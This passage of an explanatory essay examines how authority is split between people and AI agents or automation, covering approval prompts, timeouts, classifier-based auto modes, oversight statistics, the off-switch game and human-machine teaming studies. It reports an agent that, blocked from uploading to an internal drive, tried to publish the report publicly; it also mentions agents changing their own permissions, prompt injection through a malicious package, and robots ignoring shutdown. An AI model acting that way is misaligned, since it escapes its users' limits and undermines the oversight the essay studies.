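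Most software agents can stop and wait with little harm, whereas a car has to be in one lane or the other when it reaches the junction. The designer of a software agent therefore has more freedom to choose what happens when the person doesn't answer.

### Four ways to divide authority

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex combine four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who can start a change | Who can stop an action | If the person doesn't answer |
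|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions set in advance | The user or an administrator, by writing a rule | The software, by applying the rule | The rule applies |
| Approval prompt | The agent, by attempting something that no rule settles | The user, by refusing | The agent waits, skips the action or goes ahead, depending on the product |
| Interruption | The user, at any time | The user | The agent keeps working |
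| Return of control | The agent, by asking a question, or the software, after several blocked actions | The user, by handing the work back | The work waits, ends or continues with a default |

A developer can write a rule that lets the agent run a project's tests but never upload code. According to Anthropic, the software around the model enforces such rules, so a ban holds even if the model misreads its instructions. Telling the agent "don't push" in conversation is less secure. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model treats that instruction as a reason to block uploads, but the instruction can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation.

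An approval prompt works like step 5 of the ten-step scale, because the agent acts only if the person says yes. *Mixed-Initiative Context* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to conversation history. The assistant can suggest moving a side topic to its own branch, but it moves nothing until the user agrees.

Interrupting the agent is closer to a veto, because the user can stop it without its consent. But she has to be watching, and if she notices an action late, it may already be finished.

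In these systems, the agent can give up control but can't take more of it, so they are not fully mixed-initiative. In Claude Code, the user can press a key to switch to a mode with fewer checks. By default, auto mode blocks the agent from sending keystrokes to its own interface, which Anthropic treats as an attempt by the agent to change its own permissions.

### When nobody answers

Products differ in how they treat silence, and one product can treat it differently in different situations.

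| Situation | If no answer comes |
|---|---|
| Claude Code's developer kit asks for permission | The agent stays paused indefinitely |
| Claude Code asks a multiple-choice question | It waits, unless the user has set a time limit |
| Claude Code runs unattended in manual mode and needs approval | The software denies the action |
| Claude Code's server doesn't return a safety verdict | The software denies the action |
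| Codex's reviewing agent runs out of time | Codex tells the main agent that this doesn't prove the action unsafe |

The rule in the first row is recent. Anthropic now lets a permission request stay open for as long as the developer's program keeps running. Under earlier instructions, which still appear in jaan-to's *Handle approvals and user input*, a request counted as refused if no one replied within 60 seconds.

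The rule for questions also changed in 2026. For a time, Claude Code answered its own question if the user had not done so after 60 seconds. One user complained in *make claude code wait for your answer again* that this was too short. In July, Anthropic turned the timer off by default. Users can still set one, and the agent then takes whichever option is selected in the dialog when time runs out, according to Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*.

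Thariq Shihipar, the engineer who introduced the timer, wrote on Hacker News that questions had been holding up long jobs. He had not designed the questions as a safety gate, but accepted that some users had come to treat them as one. This is understandable, because if an agent asks whether to keep or delete old records and picks the selected option after a minute without an answer, the order of the options determines what happens to the records.

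Other products have had the same problem. Aident's *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* describes how questions in Codex's planning mode can resolve automatically after 60 seconds. In *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that the agent had asked up to ten questions at once, then continued before the user had finished answering and discarded the answers already written. OpenClaw tries to limit the number of questions instead. According to *Ask user*, its agent pauses only for decisions that belong to the user, not for routine confirmation.

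A single time limit on waiting for a person's answer can't suit both payments and overnight jobs. Waiting is the safer default for a payment or a message to a customer, since a late payment is usually easier to correct than a wrong one. It's a poor default for an overnight job, because a trivial question in the first five minutes can hold up the work all night.

### What older research offers

The Electric Elves project showed in 2000 that a fixed time limit works badly when users differ in how quickly they can answer. Mirsky and colleagues argue that designers of today's agents should use the planned strategies that replaced the fixed limit, which weigh the quality of the user's and the agent's decisions against the harm caused by delay. They also draw on later versions of these strategies, for urgent tasks and for actions that a person can interrupt, and on models that estimate whether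 a question is worth disturbing the user for.

Mirsky and colleagues find several things missing from current systems. Users normally describe the result they want in much more detail than the authority they are giving the agent. A user may have meant to let the agent gather information but to make the important decisions herself. Connecting several agents and tools also doesn't settle who is responsible for each part of the job, or how the plan should change when one of them can't do its part. The researchers want the software to keep a record of responsibilities and unfinished commitments, so that a failure leads to coordination and not just another call to the model.

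The old methods also need to be extended. An Electric Elf chose among a few known actions, such as postponing a meeting, but an agent with many tools has to allow for uncertainty about what a tool will do, whether anyone can undo the result, what the user has permitted and whether she is available. Handing her a decision is also pointless if she lacks the context, time or expertise to make it.

### A second model that approves

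Since August 2026, fewer of Claude Code's approval requests have gone to the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most of its plans would start in auto mode, in which a second model, called the classifier, reviews the agent's actions. It works in this order:

1. The software applies the user's own rules, with some exceptions. For example, it ignores a rule that would let the agent run any program it likes.
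2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, apart from protected ones.
3. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, and blocks actions that are destructive or go beyond the user's request.
4. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. Once she approves an action, auto mode resumes.

Codex sends approval requests to the user by default, but the user can have a reviewing agent decide them instead. OpenAI's version ends Codex's turn after the reviewer refuses three requests in a row, or ten of the last 50.

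OpenAI's reason for using a separate reviewer is that developers optimise the main agent to finish the task, which puts pressure on it to treat an approval requirement as one more obstacle. Anthropic saw this happen with an agent its own staff were using. When the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked the attempt.

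The user can overrule the reviewer, but only narrowly. In Codex, her approval covers one retry of the exact action that the reviewer refused. In Claude Code, she has to name the shared branch of the code that the agent may overwrite. Saying "you can force-push" is not enough, and her approval normally covers that one action. For some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

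She therefore keeps formal authority, but in practice the classifier controls most of the actions that used to need her approval. Auto mode also discourages the agent from stopping to ask clarifying questions, so she has fewer chances to take part.

### How often people approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people supervised Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. The table covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

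| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needed no approvals | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | More than 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking each action and watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. That's plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. The people who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the tool enough to keep using it.

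In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. In 500,000 sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But in a sample of completed turns, only 11% of the agent's stops were to get approval for an action, while 35% were to offer a choice of approaches.

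Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for simple ones (87%). A model classified the actions and sometimes identified a person where there was none, so the true involvement figures are probably lower. Some agents traded cryptocurrency with little human direction, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

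#### Do people read the prompts?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, according to Anthropic's figures from August 2026. Anthropic suggests that many people approve prompts by reflex.

The 97% alone is weak evidence of this, since nearly all the requests may have been harmless. OpenAI's reviewing agent approves 99.1% of the actions sent to it, according to figures in *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (Vaughan, 2026). The two products don't ask for approval of the same things, but a reviewer can clearly check every request and still approve nearly all of them.

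An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Partway through a coding session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were taking part in a study, but not what it measured.

| | Dangerous commands blocked |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 (13.6%) |
| Classifier | 937 (89%) |
| Classifier but not the tester | 800 |
| Tester but not the classifier | 6 |

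Testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the decline in attention that Bainbridge described among plant operators. If both the tester and the classifier had been able to block each command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, who might check a command more carefully if it could delete their own work. But the gap is so large that greater care would probably close only part of it.

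Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is less reliable because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He worries most that an attacker can hide instructions in material the agent reads. For example, a malicious third-party code package could tell the agent to run a second package before testing, and the second could steal data. He isn't sure how any version of auto mode could prevent this. He prefers to keep agents away from data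 and tools that could do harm.

### The off-switch game

Whether an agent should leave a decision to a person depends on how much the person's answer is worth. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) modelled this in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot can take an action, switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide whether to allow the action. Switching off is worth 0 to the person, and the action is worth *U*, which she knows but the robot doesn't.

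If the person always decides correctly, she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. The robot's three choices then have these expected values:

- Acting at once: the average of *U*
- Switching off: 0
- Waiting for the person: the average of *U*, with every negative value replaced by 0

Waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of *U*, because the person will allow the action when *U* is positive and stop it when *U* is negative. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, even though its only aim is to serve her wishes.

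Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent is about to delete some old files. It estimates an 80% chance that deleting them is worth 10 to the user and a 20% chance that it is worth −30. Deleting them at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. First asking someone who is always right is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average.

People make mistakes, however. If the user approves a share *g* of good actions and blocks a share *b* of bad ones, asking changes the expected value by

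0.2 × 30 × *b* − 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *g*)

The first term is the harm that she prevents, and the second is the benefit that she loses by refusing good actions.

| Who answers | Bad actions blocked | Good actions approved | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who is always right | 100% | 100% | 8 |
| A reviewer as good as Anthropic's classifier at blocking | 89% | 100% | 7.3 |
| A person as good as the average tester at blocking | 13.6% | 100% | 2.8 |
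| The same person, who also refuses some good actions | 13.6% | 85% | 1.6 |

In the last row, asking is worse than deleting the files without permission. In the third row, asking is better by only 0.8, so it isn't worth doing if the harm from interrupting her is greater than that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised this limit themselves. The robot gains less by deferring to a person who makes more mistakes.

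The gain also shrinks toward zero as the agent becomes more certain. If it puts the chance that deletion is good at 99.9%, even an infallible person adds only 0.001 × 30 = 0.03. This is harmless if the estimate is right. But if the agent has misunderstood what the files are for, it won't ask when it most needs the answer. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) makes this objection and shows that a robot with a faulty model of what people want may ignore an order to shut down.

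*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines the opposite risk. A robot that works out what an imperfect person really wants does better than one that follows her every order, provided its model of her wishes is good enough. An agent can't easily tell whether its own model is good enough, which is an argument for enforcing some limits outside the model.

### What companies and lawmakers require

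Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models must accept shutdown, and they must fail at a task if the only alternative is to work around the rules. An agent that was 99.9% sure about the files would still have to stop when told to. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

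The draft settles who has the final say once a person tells the agent to stop, but the usage data suggest that people often don't notice when they should do so. Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, since this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. It would prefer regulators to ask whether people can monitor an agent and step in. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view, but its experiment with the testers supports its point about approval prompts. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

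Article 14 of the EU's AI Act takes a broadly similar approach. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, so it would apply to a recruitment agent but not to most coding agents. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. She should also stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. The article doesn't generally require her to approve each action, although two people must confirm some biometric identifications.

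The 2024 text applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Most providers therefore probably have until the end of 2027 to comply.

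## Do teams perform better when neither side leads?

Rothfuß argues for equal authority because a leader can ignore a partner who has useful information. He tested this in a driving simulator in which the person and the car each had part of the relevant information at a junction. The teams lost less time when neither side led. It is less clear that equal authority was the reason, and the results of several other experiments differ.

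### Four designs on one grid

The 33 participants (27 men and 6 women, average age 29) all had driving licences, but instead of driving, each sat in a simulated automated car and chose directions on a touchscreen. The car crossed a grid of 12 by 8 junctions from one corner to the opposite one, and the participant aimed to arrive as soon as possible. At most junctions, the participant and the car had to agree whether to go left, right or straight on.

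The drive from one junction to the next took 14.5 seconds on a clear road. On some roads, another vehicle slowed the drive. A car added 3.6 seconds, a van 7.3, a bus 14.5 and a truck 29. Rothfuß counts delay in steps of 3.6 seconds, so a truck adds eight steps.

The participant could see the vehicles at the next junction but nothing beyond it. The car's planner had traffic data for the whole grid, but its data on the next junction was sometimes wrong. The fastest route passed 17 junctions, and the planner had false information at six of them. The two sides strongly preferred different roads at six junctions, only one side had a strong preference at eight, and they agreed at three.

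After a three-second countdown, the participant and the planner had nine seconds to agree. The participant had to choose first, and the planner then showed its preferred option. Each participant drove the grid once with each of four designs, in varying order. Rothfuß rotated the map between runs so that participants wouldn't recognise it.

| Design | What the planner did if it disagreed | Whose choice stood after nine seconds without agreement |
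|---|---|---|
| Human leads | Accepted the person's choice | The person's |
| Machine leads | Kept to its own choice | The machine's |
| Negotiation | Conceded step by step | The person's |
| War of attrition | Held out until waiting no longer seemed worth the cost | The machine's |

The last column gives the fallback rule that is missing from Rothfuß's general argument about deadlines. He didn't tell participants which design was running, so a participant in the human-led run didn't know she was the leader.

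### The results

Rothfuß scored each run by the delay it added to the fastest possible route, and participants rated the planner on five-point scales. He compared the 66 runs that had a leader with the 66 that had none using the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the runs together and checks whether one group's ranks are higher than chance would explain. A statistic above 3.84 counts as significant.

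| Measure | Statistic | Without a leader |
|---|---|---|
| Extra delay | 72.1 | Less |
| Satisfaction with the cooperation | 83.8 | Higher |
| Reliability of the planner's behaviour | 52.5 | Higher |
| How intuitive the interaction was | 24.2 | Higher |
| How transparent the planner's behaviour was | 7.6 | Lower |

Rothfuß plots the extra delays without stating the averages. Judging roughly from the statistic, a randomly chosen run with a leader would have a longer delay than a randomly chosen run without one about nine times in ten.

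The analysis has two problems. The statistic for delay fell to 64.8 when Rothfuß compared the four designs separately. Splitting the same runs into more groups can't lower this statistic, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong. The test also assumes that a different person drove each run, but the same 33 people drove with all four designs. Neither problem is likely to overturn such a large difference.

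Negotiation and the war of attrition each led to less delay than either leader design, and Rothfuß found no difference between them. Both scored lower on transparency than the human-led design, which makes sense because a planner that always yields to the human is easy to predict. Neither scored significantly lower on transparency than the machine-led design.

Participants called the machine "too dominant" when it led and complained that it took no responsibility when it followed. But their satisfaction also fell as extra delay rose, with an average correlation of −0.81, and after every junction the screen showed how much delay the choice had caused. So people may have liked the designs without a leader mainly because those designs got them there sooner.

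Rothfuß concludes in the thesis that cooperation between equals outperforms both human and machine leadership. Rothfus, Worner and colleagues (2023) more cautiously write that it "may be beneficial" to design machines as equal partners in their journal article on the experiment, *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making Outperforms Individualism and Autonomy*.

### Equal authority or pooled information?

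An example with invented figures, all in delay steps, shows how a team without a leader can do better than either side alone. A truck blocks the road straight ahead, but the planner hasn't detected it.

| Road | Delay the person sees at the junction | Delay the planner expects at the junction | Delay further on, known only to the planner | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
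| Straight on | 8 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Right | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

If the person leads, they turn left because that road looks clearest, and lose nine steps. If the planner leads, it goes straight because it expects to lose a total of one step that way, but it also loses nine. The right turn is the best road and the second choice of both. Suppose they negotiate instead, with the planner conceding at 0.3, its starting rate in the simulator. The person chooses at once and concedes at 0.2, the average rate from Rothfuß's earlier study. They then agree on the right turn after 7.6 of the nine seconds.

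The two sides combined what they knew only by showing which roads each would accept, without telling each other anything about traffic. If the person had refused to concede, she would have got the left turn and lost nine steps, just as she would have as leader.

A simpler design could reach the same result. If the screen showed the planner's figures for the traffic further on, the person could add the delays she sees, get totals of 9, 9 and 5, and turn right on her own authority. Rothfuß left out this kind of design because he thought the situations were too clear for decision support to help. That is hard to accept, since the participants couldn't see beyond the next junction.

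The experiment can't separate the effects of equal authority from those of pooled information. In the runs without a leader, the planner could influence the outcome and the two sides could combine what they knew. In the human-led runs, the person might see which road the planner preferred, but she learned nothing about how much worse her own choice was because the planner yielded without resistance.

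One result suggests that pooling mattered more than who had the last word. Rothfuß found no difference in delay between negotiation and the war of attrition, even though they gave the last word to opposite sides. If having the last word had been decisive, one might expect a difference, at least if many disagreements lasted until the deadline.

A better test would add a condition in which a human leader can see the planner's figures. If bargaining still led to better performance, more of the improvement could be attributed to equal authority. The experiment comparing NEMICS with EMICS has a similar limitation, because NEMICS both negotiated and yielded, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

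Rothfuß also built the grid so that each side had something to contribute at many junctions. On a familiar route with accurate traffic data, the planner might be right nearly every time, and bargaining would add little.

### When the machine is the better planner

Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, gave people a task in which the machine had a clear advantage. Each of 24 participants worked with a robot and a human assistant to build a Lego model from eight kits of parts. The team had to fetch and inspect each kit before building it. The robot could only fetch, and no more than two team members could fetch at once because there were two inspection stations.

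The study tested who should assign the tasks. Every participant tried three arrangements, in varying order, and the robot sequenced the tasks in all of them.

| Who assigned the tasks | Time to schedule (s) | Time to assemble (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot | 30 | 520 | 550 |
| The participant chose her own tasks, and the robot assigned the rest | 108 | 564 | 672 |
| The participant | 315 | 582 | 897 |

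Most of the difference in total time came from scheduling. The participants were scheduling for the first time, with pen and paper, and would probably have got quicker with practice. But the robot also made better schedules, which the team carried out in about 11% less time than the participants' schedules.

Gombolay and colleagues had expected people to like the middle arrangement best, because it let them choose their own work while the robot organised the rest, but people were most willing to work with the robot again when it assigned everything. They had not been told their times, so they were not simply reacting to a score, though they could probably tell when the work went smoothly. Some disagreed, and one called it "soul-sucking" to take the thinking away from workers.

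The middle arrangement divides the decisions between the two sides so that they never have to bargain over the same one, which means it isn't equal authority in Rothfuß's sense. The more important difference from the driving simulator is what each side knew. The robot's algorithm had the expected time for every person and task, and the participants received the same figures when they had to assign work. They could add their own preferences, such as which jobs they enjoyed, but they had nothing like the simulator's hidden truck to report.

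Gombolay and colleagues repeated the experiment with 24 people and a human co-leader in place of the robot. The co-leader pretended to work out schedules by hand while the experimenters ran the same algorithm. This time, people's ratings hardly depended on who assigned the tasks. They also felt more liked, appreciated and understood by the human co-leader. People therefore seem to hand authority to some competent partners more eagerly than to others. Their opinion of the robot may have improved more because they had expected less of it.

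Gombolay and colleagues recommend giving robots as much autonomy as possible in coordinating a team, which goes further than their evidence supports. The participants came from around a university campus, worked with the robot for a single 90-minute session, and were not at risk of losing their jobs to it. People who do the work for years may care more about who assigns it.

A later experiment with 21 pharmaceutical industry employees found no such preference. A robot assembled medical injectors, and either the robot or the person decided which devices to test and who should test them. The participants also had to solve a puzzle on a laptop. About half preferred to decide themselves and half preferred the robot to decide, even though deciding themselves increased their workload.

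### When the workload changes

In the injector experiment, the better leader depended on how hard the puzzle was. With an easy puzzle, people who had authority took on more of the testing, which helped the robot, but they solved fewer puzzles. With a hard puzzle, they did less of the testing than the robot would have assigned them and didn't solve more puzzles. Each group had only ten or eleven people, so the pattern is tentative.

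Ge, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Human–Automation Authority Allocation on Multitasking Performance under Workload Conditions*, studied what happens when the workload changes during the task. Participants had to multitask like pilots, using a joystick to keep a moving target centred while monitoring a system and managing resources. In a first experiment with 23 people, joystick accuracy fell from 76% to 55% when the workload rose, according to Asia Research News' *Lingnan University joint study*, while performance on the other two tasks suffered little.

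The second experiment, with 69 people, compared two ways to allocate authority. In the human-led version, the operator decided when to hand a task to the automation and when to take it back. In what Ge and colleagues call the "shared" version, the system detected changes in workload, then took over or returned tasks automatically.

| | Human-led | "Shared" |
|---|---|---|
| Workload rises | Worse | Better |
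| Workload falls | Better | Worse |
| Fatigue | Lower | Higher |

The system could take over the joystick task when the workload rose, before the operator fell behind, but when the workload dropped again, the system handed the task back to an operator who had stopped following it and needed time to catch up. The shared version also caused conflicts between the operator and the system.

A designer might combine the two by letting the system take over when the workload rises and letting the operator decide when to take the task back, but Ge and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't test equal authority, since their shared version has no bargaining and lets the system act without the operator's consent. The 92 participants in the two experiments were university students, so the results may not hold for the airline pilots the researchers have in mind.

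Experienced pilots also did better when they had a say in the handover. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 US Army aviators who had flown about 2,600 hours on average. The aviators did a similar set of tasks while an automated assistant used a model of their workload to choose which task to take over. It took over the task automatically in half the sessions, and in the others it suggested the handover and waited for the pilot to activate the automation.

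The pilots understood the situation much better when the handover was voluntary. They also relied on the automation more appropriately and spent less time checking a task it was already doing. The assistant still provided its estimate of when the pilot needed help, but the pilot made the final decision. These results give some support to the idea that a person can lead and still benefit from the machine's information.

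Vogl and colleagues also compared a display that explained the automation's state and reasoning with one that showed less. The explanations increased workload, which the researchers had expected them to reduce, and the pilots understood more with the simpler display. Any design that pools information on a screen has to allow for the effort of reading it. A few delay figures at a junction are probably manageable, but a running commentary might not be. Rothfuß's objection to sending people all the planner's data is stronger in a busy cockpit than in a car whose passenger has nothing else to do.

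### Changing leaders and advisers

*Engineering Shared Leadership for Human and Autonomy Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (More, 2025) compared shared and centralised leadership in teams of a person and several autonomous agents doing object-recognition tasks. The teams performed better when the person and the agents shared leadership, and participants reported more collaboration and more deference to expertise.

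When leadership was shared, the participants gradually adopted a pattern in which one member claimed the lead and another granted it, so the team often had a leader, though not always the same one. In an earlier experiment with simulated search-and-rescue drones, More found that an agent's perceived competence predicted whether people would choose it as leader, while trust influenced some people's choices more than others'.

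These results support letting the lead pass to whichever side is better at the task. That is more like the switching rule Banik and Hovakimyan tested on a simulated drone than like two equals bargaining over each decision. Their rule performed better than keeping either leader permanently.

Cui's *Decision-Making Dilemma in Human-Automation Interaction* included the kind of informed leader missing from Rothfuß's comparison. In an experiment with 881 people on a gaming platform, either the person decided how to divide tasks with the automation, an intelligent system decided, or the system gave advice that the person could accept or reject. No approach was best throughout, and the results depended on how uncertain the task was and how expert the person was. This is by far the largest of these experiments, but it had no version in which the two sides bargained as equals.

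### When bargaining beats the better leader

A simple model helps to explain why the experiments disagree. Suppose a junction has only two roads, one of them right. If the person and the machine choose the same road, they take it. If they disagree, they bargain, and *r* is the chance that they end up on the right road. The team is then right with probability

(chance that both are right) + *r* × (chance that they disagree).

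A team with a leader also succeeds when both sides are right, and when they disagree and the leader is right. Bargaining therefore does better than a leader only if *r* is higher than the share of disagreements in which that leader is right. The next table uses invented figures and sets *r* at 75%.

| Person right | Machine right | Mistakes | They disagree | Better leader is right | Bargaining team is right |
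|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | Independent | 32% | 80% | 88% |
| 80% | 80% | Mostly the same | 4% | 80% | 81% |
| 70% | 95% | Independent | 32% | 95% | 90.5% |

If both sides are equally able and make independent mistakes, each is right in half of their disagreements, so bargaining helps if it picks the right answer more than half the time. If both sides rely on much the same information, they make the same mistakes, and bargaining can correct little. In the last row, the machine is right in 89% of disagreements, so bargaining that finds the right road in only 75% of them makes the team do worse than if the machine decided. Gombolay's robot was probably in a similar position.

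Soeffker and Shyshova (2025) ask whether it is appropriate to put a human in charge of a more reliable decision-maker, particularly where people are known to be unreliable. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that people can make decisions worse by overriding an accurate AI, for example when a doctor dismisses a possible cancer that the system has flagged. Bargaining would reduce this harm if the person sometimes gave way, but the team would still reject some of the machine's correct judgments.

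Average accuracy is only part of the answer, however. A planner that is right at 95% of junctions may be wrong at nearly every one where a van has just stopped in the lane, and those are the junctions where the passenger can help. Ideally, the side with the relevant information would hold out longer. Rothfuß's models approximate this by making a side persist when it estimates that it has more to lose. This works if the passenger sees the van and the planner rates the two roads almost equally, but it works badly if the planner hasn't detected the van and estimates with high confidence that its own road is much faster.

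The simulator's settings weakened this signal further. At every junction, Rothfuß rescaled the planner's values so that its best road was worth 1 and its worst 0. The planner's persistence therefore reflected how the middle road compared with the other two, but not whether a bad choice would waste ten seconds or two minutes.

Bargaining also takes time. In the simulator it caused no delay, because the car kept driving towards the junction while the two sides negotiated. In Gombolay's experiment, the assembly couldn't start until someone had assigned the tasks, so the five minutes participants spent on this delayed the team.

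The first row of the table gives an idea of how much delay is worth accepting. If taking a wrong road adds 100 seconds to the trip, raising accuracy from 80% to 88% saves eight seconds per junction on average. Since the two sides disagree at only 32% of junctions, this comes to 25 seconds per disagreement. Bargaining is worthwhile if it delays the car by less than that, but there is no time for it in a skid.

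Deciding also takes the person's attention. A passenger with 12 seconds and nothing else to do can look at the road, compare it with the planner's offer and decide whether to give way. If she is on a phone call, she may do better to let the planner choose, even if she knows about the van.

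## Can equal authority be stable?

Equality between a passenger and a route planner can mean equal formal rights, so that neither side's choice has priority. It can also mean equal influence, so that each side's choice is followed about equally often over many junctions. A third meaning is a balance that neither side would benefit from changing.

An arrangement can have equal rights, equal influence or stability without having the other two. Rothfuß's negotiation model gives the two sides equal rights, but a passenger who always waits gets the road she wants every time. Two friends who switch drivers every hour have unequal rights at any moment but equal influence over the day. If passengers have learned to yield to planners that hold out, that habit can be stable even though it is unequal.

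### Why no fixed rule treats both sides and both roads alike

Suppose the passenger wants to turn left and the planner wants to go straight on. Unless it uses chance or some further information, no rule can always pick a road, ignore which side made which request, and favour neither road. If the rule picks left here, it must also pick left when the two sides swap requests, because it ignores who asked for what. But swapping the requests has the same effect as swapping the roads, so a rule that favours neither road would have to pick straight on. The same contradiction arises if the rule picks straight on in the first case.

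1. Swap the two sides, so that the passenger wants to go straight on and the planner wants to turn left. The rule ignores who made which request, so it still picks left.
2. Go back to the original case and swap the two roads instead. Again, the passenger wants to go straight on and the planner wants to turn left. The rule doesn't favour either road, so its choice has to change with the swap, and it picks straight on.
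3. Both swaps produce the same case, so the rule would have to pick both left and straight on.

The same contradiction follows if the rule initially picks "straight on". Xia (2022) gives this proof in *Most Equitable Voting Rules* and remarks that people often regard the result as folklore because it is so simple. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) uses it as an introductory example.

The conditions go back at least to May's *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952), which showed that majority voting is the only rule for two options that meets a short list of fairness conditions. But May allowed ties. In the formula set out in Hansen's *Kenneth O. May* (2009), the options tie whenever they have equal support, as they always do when two voters disagree.

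#### More than two options

Adding options doesn't solve the problem. *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* (Bubboloni and Gori, 2015) cites a 1983 result by Moulin, which adds the condition that the rule must never pick an option if everyone prefers the same other option to it. A rule can meet all the conditions only if the number of deciders shares no factor above 1 with *n*!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, where *n* is the number of options.

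| Deciders | Two options | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| 3 | Rule exists | No rule | No rule |
| 4 | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| 5 | Rule exists | Rule exists | Rule exists |

Two deciders always fail because *n*! is even whenever the number of options, *n*, is two or more. A third road still helps in some disputes. If the passenger ranks the roads left, straight on, right and the planner ranks them in reverse, a fair rule can pick straight on, which both rank second.

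But suppose the planner's order is straight on, left, right. Swapping left and straight on then produces the same pair of rankings, so a rule that treats the roads alike can pick neither of them and is left with the right turn, which both sides like least. In the four-option example from earlier sections, the two sides' rankings are exact opposites. Swapping A with D and B with C gives the same pair of rankings and moves every option, so a fair rule can't pick any option, even B or C as a compromise.

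#### Using how much each side cares

The proof covers rules based only on how each side ranks the roads. A rule could also favour the side that would lose more. Rothfuß's models do something similar with time, but they don't resolve the case in which two mirror-image sides concede at the same moment.

If a rule favors the side with more at stake, each side has a reason to exaggerate its stakes unless exaggeration is penalized. When players in Rothfuß's 2020 study could give up points to mark a choice as important, about a third used the option often and a quarter never did. For 79% of the players, how early they conceded did not change significantly.

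A penalty like this is harder to apply to a machine, which counts the deduction as a loss only if its designer programmed it to, so the designer would still determine how often the planner insisted.

### Breaking the tie from outside

*An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026) proves that, in contests and votes in general, a rule that always produces a winner must use something arbitrary when the case itself is symmetrical, such as a coin toss, alphabetical order or a playoff. One of the paper's examples is a 2010 Wimbledon match whose final set ended 70–68. Wimbledon later capped the final set at 12–12, followed by a short playoff. The match ends sooner, but nothing in the play up to 12–12 determines who wins it. A deadline for choosing a road also ends the dispute without settling who should win.

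Bubboloni and Gori describe two common ways to break ties. One is to follow a fixed order of the options, which favours some options over others. The other is to appoint one of the deciders as tie-breaker, which favours that decider.

At the junction, the rule "if in doubt, go straight on" settles disputes by a fixed order of options. It formally treats the passenger and the planner alike, but if the planner chooses to go straight on more often than she does, more of the disputes will be settled in the planner's favour.

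#### Tossing a coin

A coin toss favours neither side and no particular road. In the four-option example, each side's favourite (A for the person, D for the machine) is worth 7 to that side and 1 to the other. If a coin picks between A and D whenever the two sides fail to agree, each side can expect (7 + 1)/2 = 4. The machine then has no reason to accept B, which is worth 3 to it, and the person has no reason to accept C, which is worth 3 to her.

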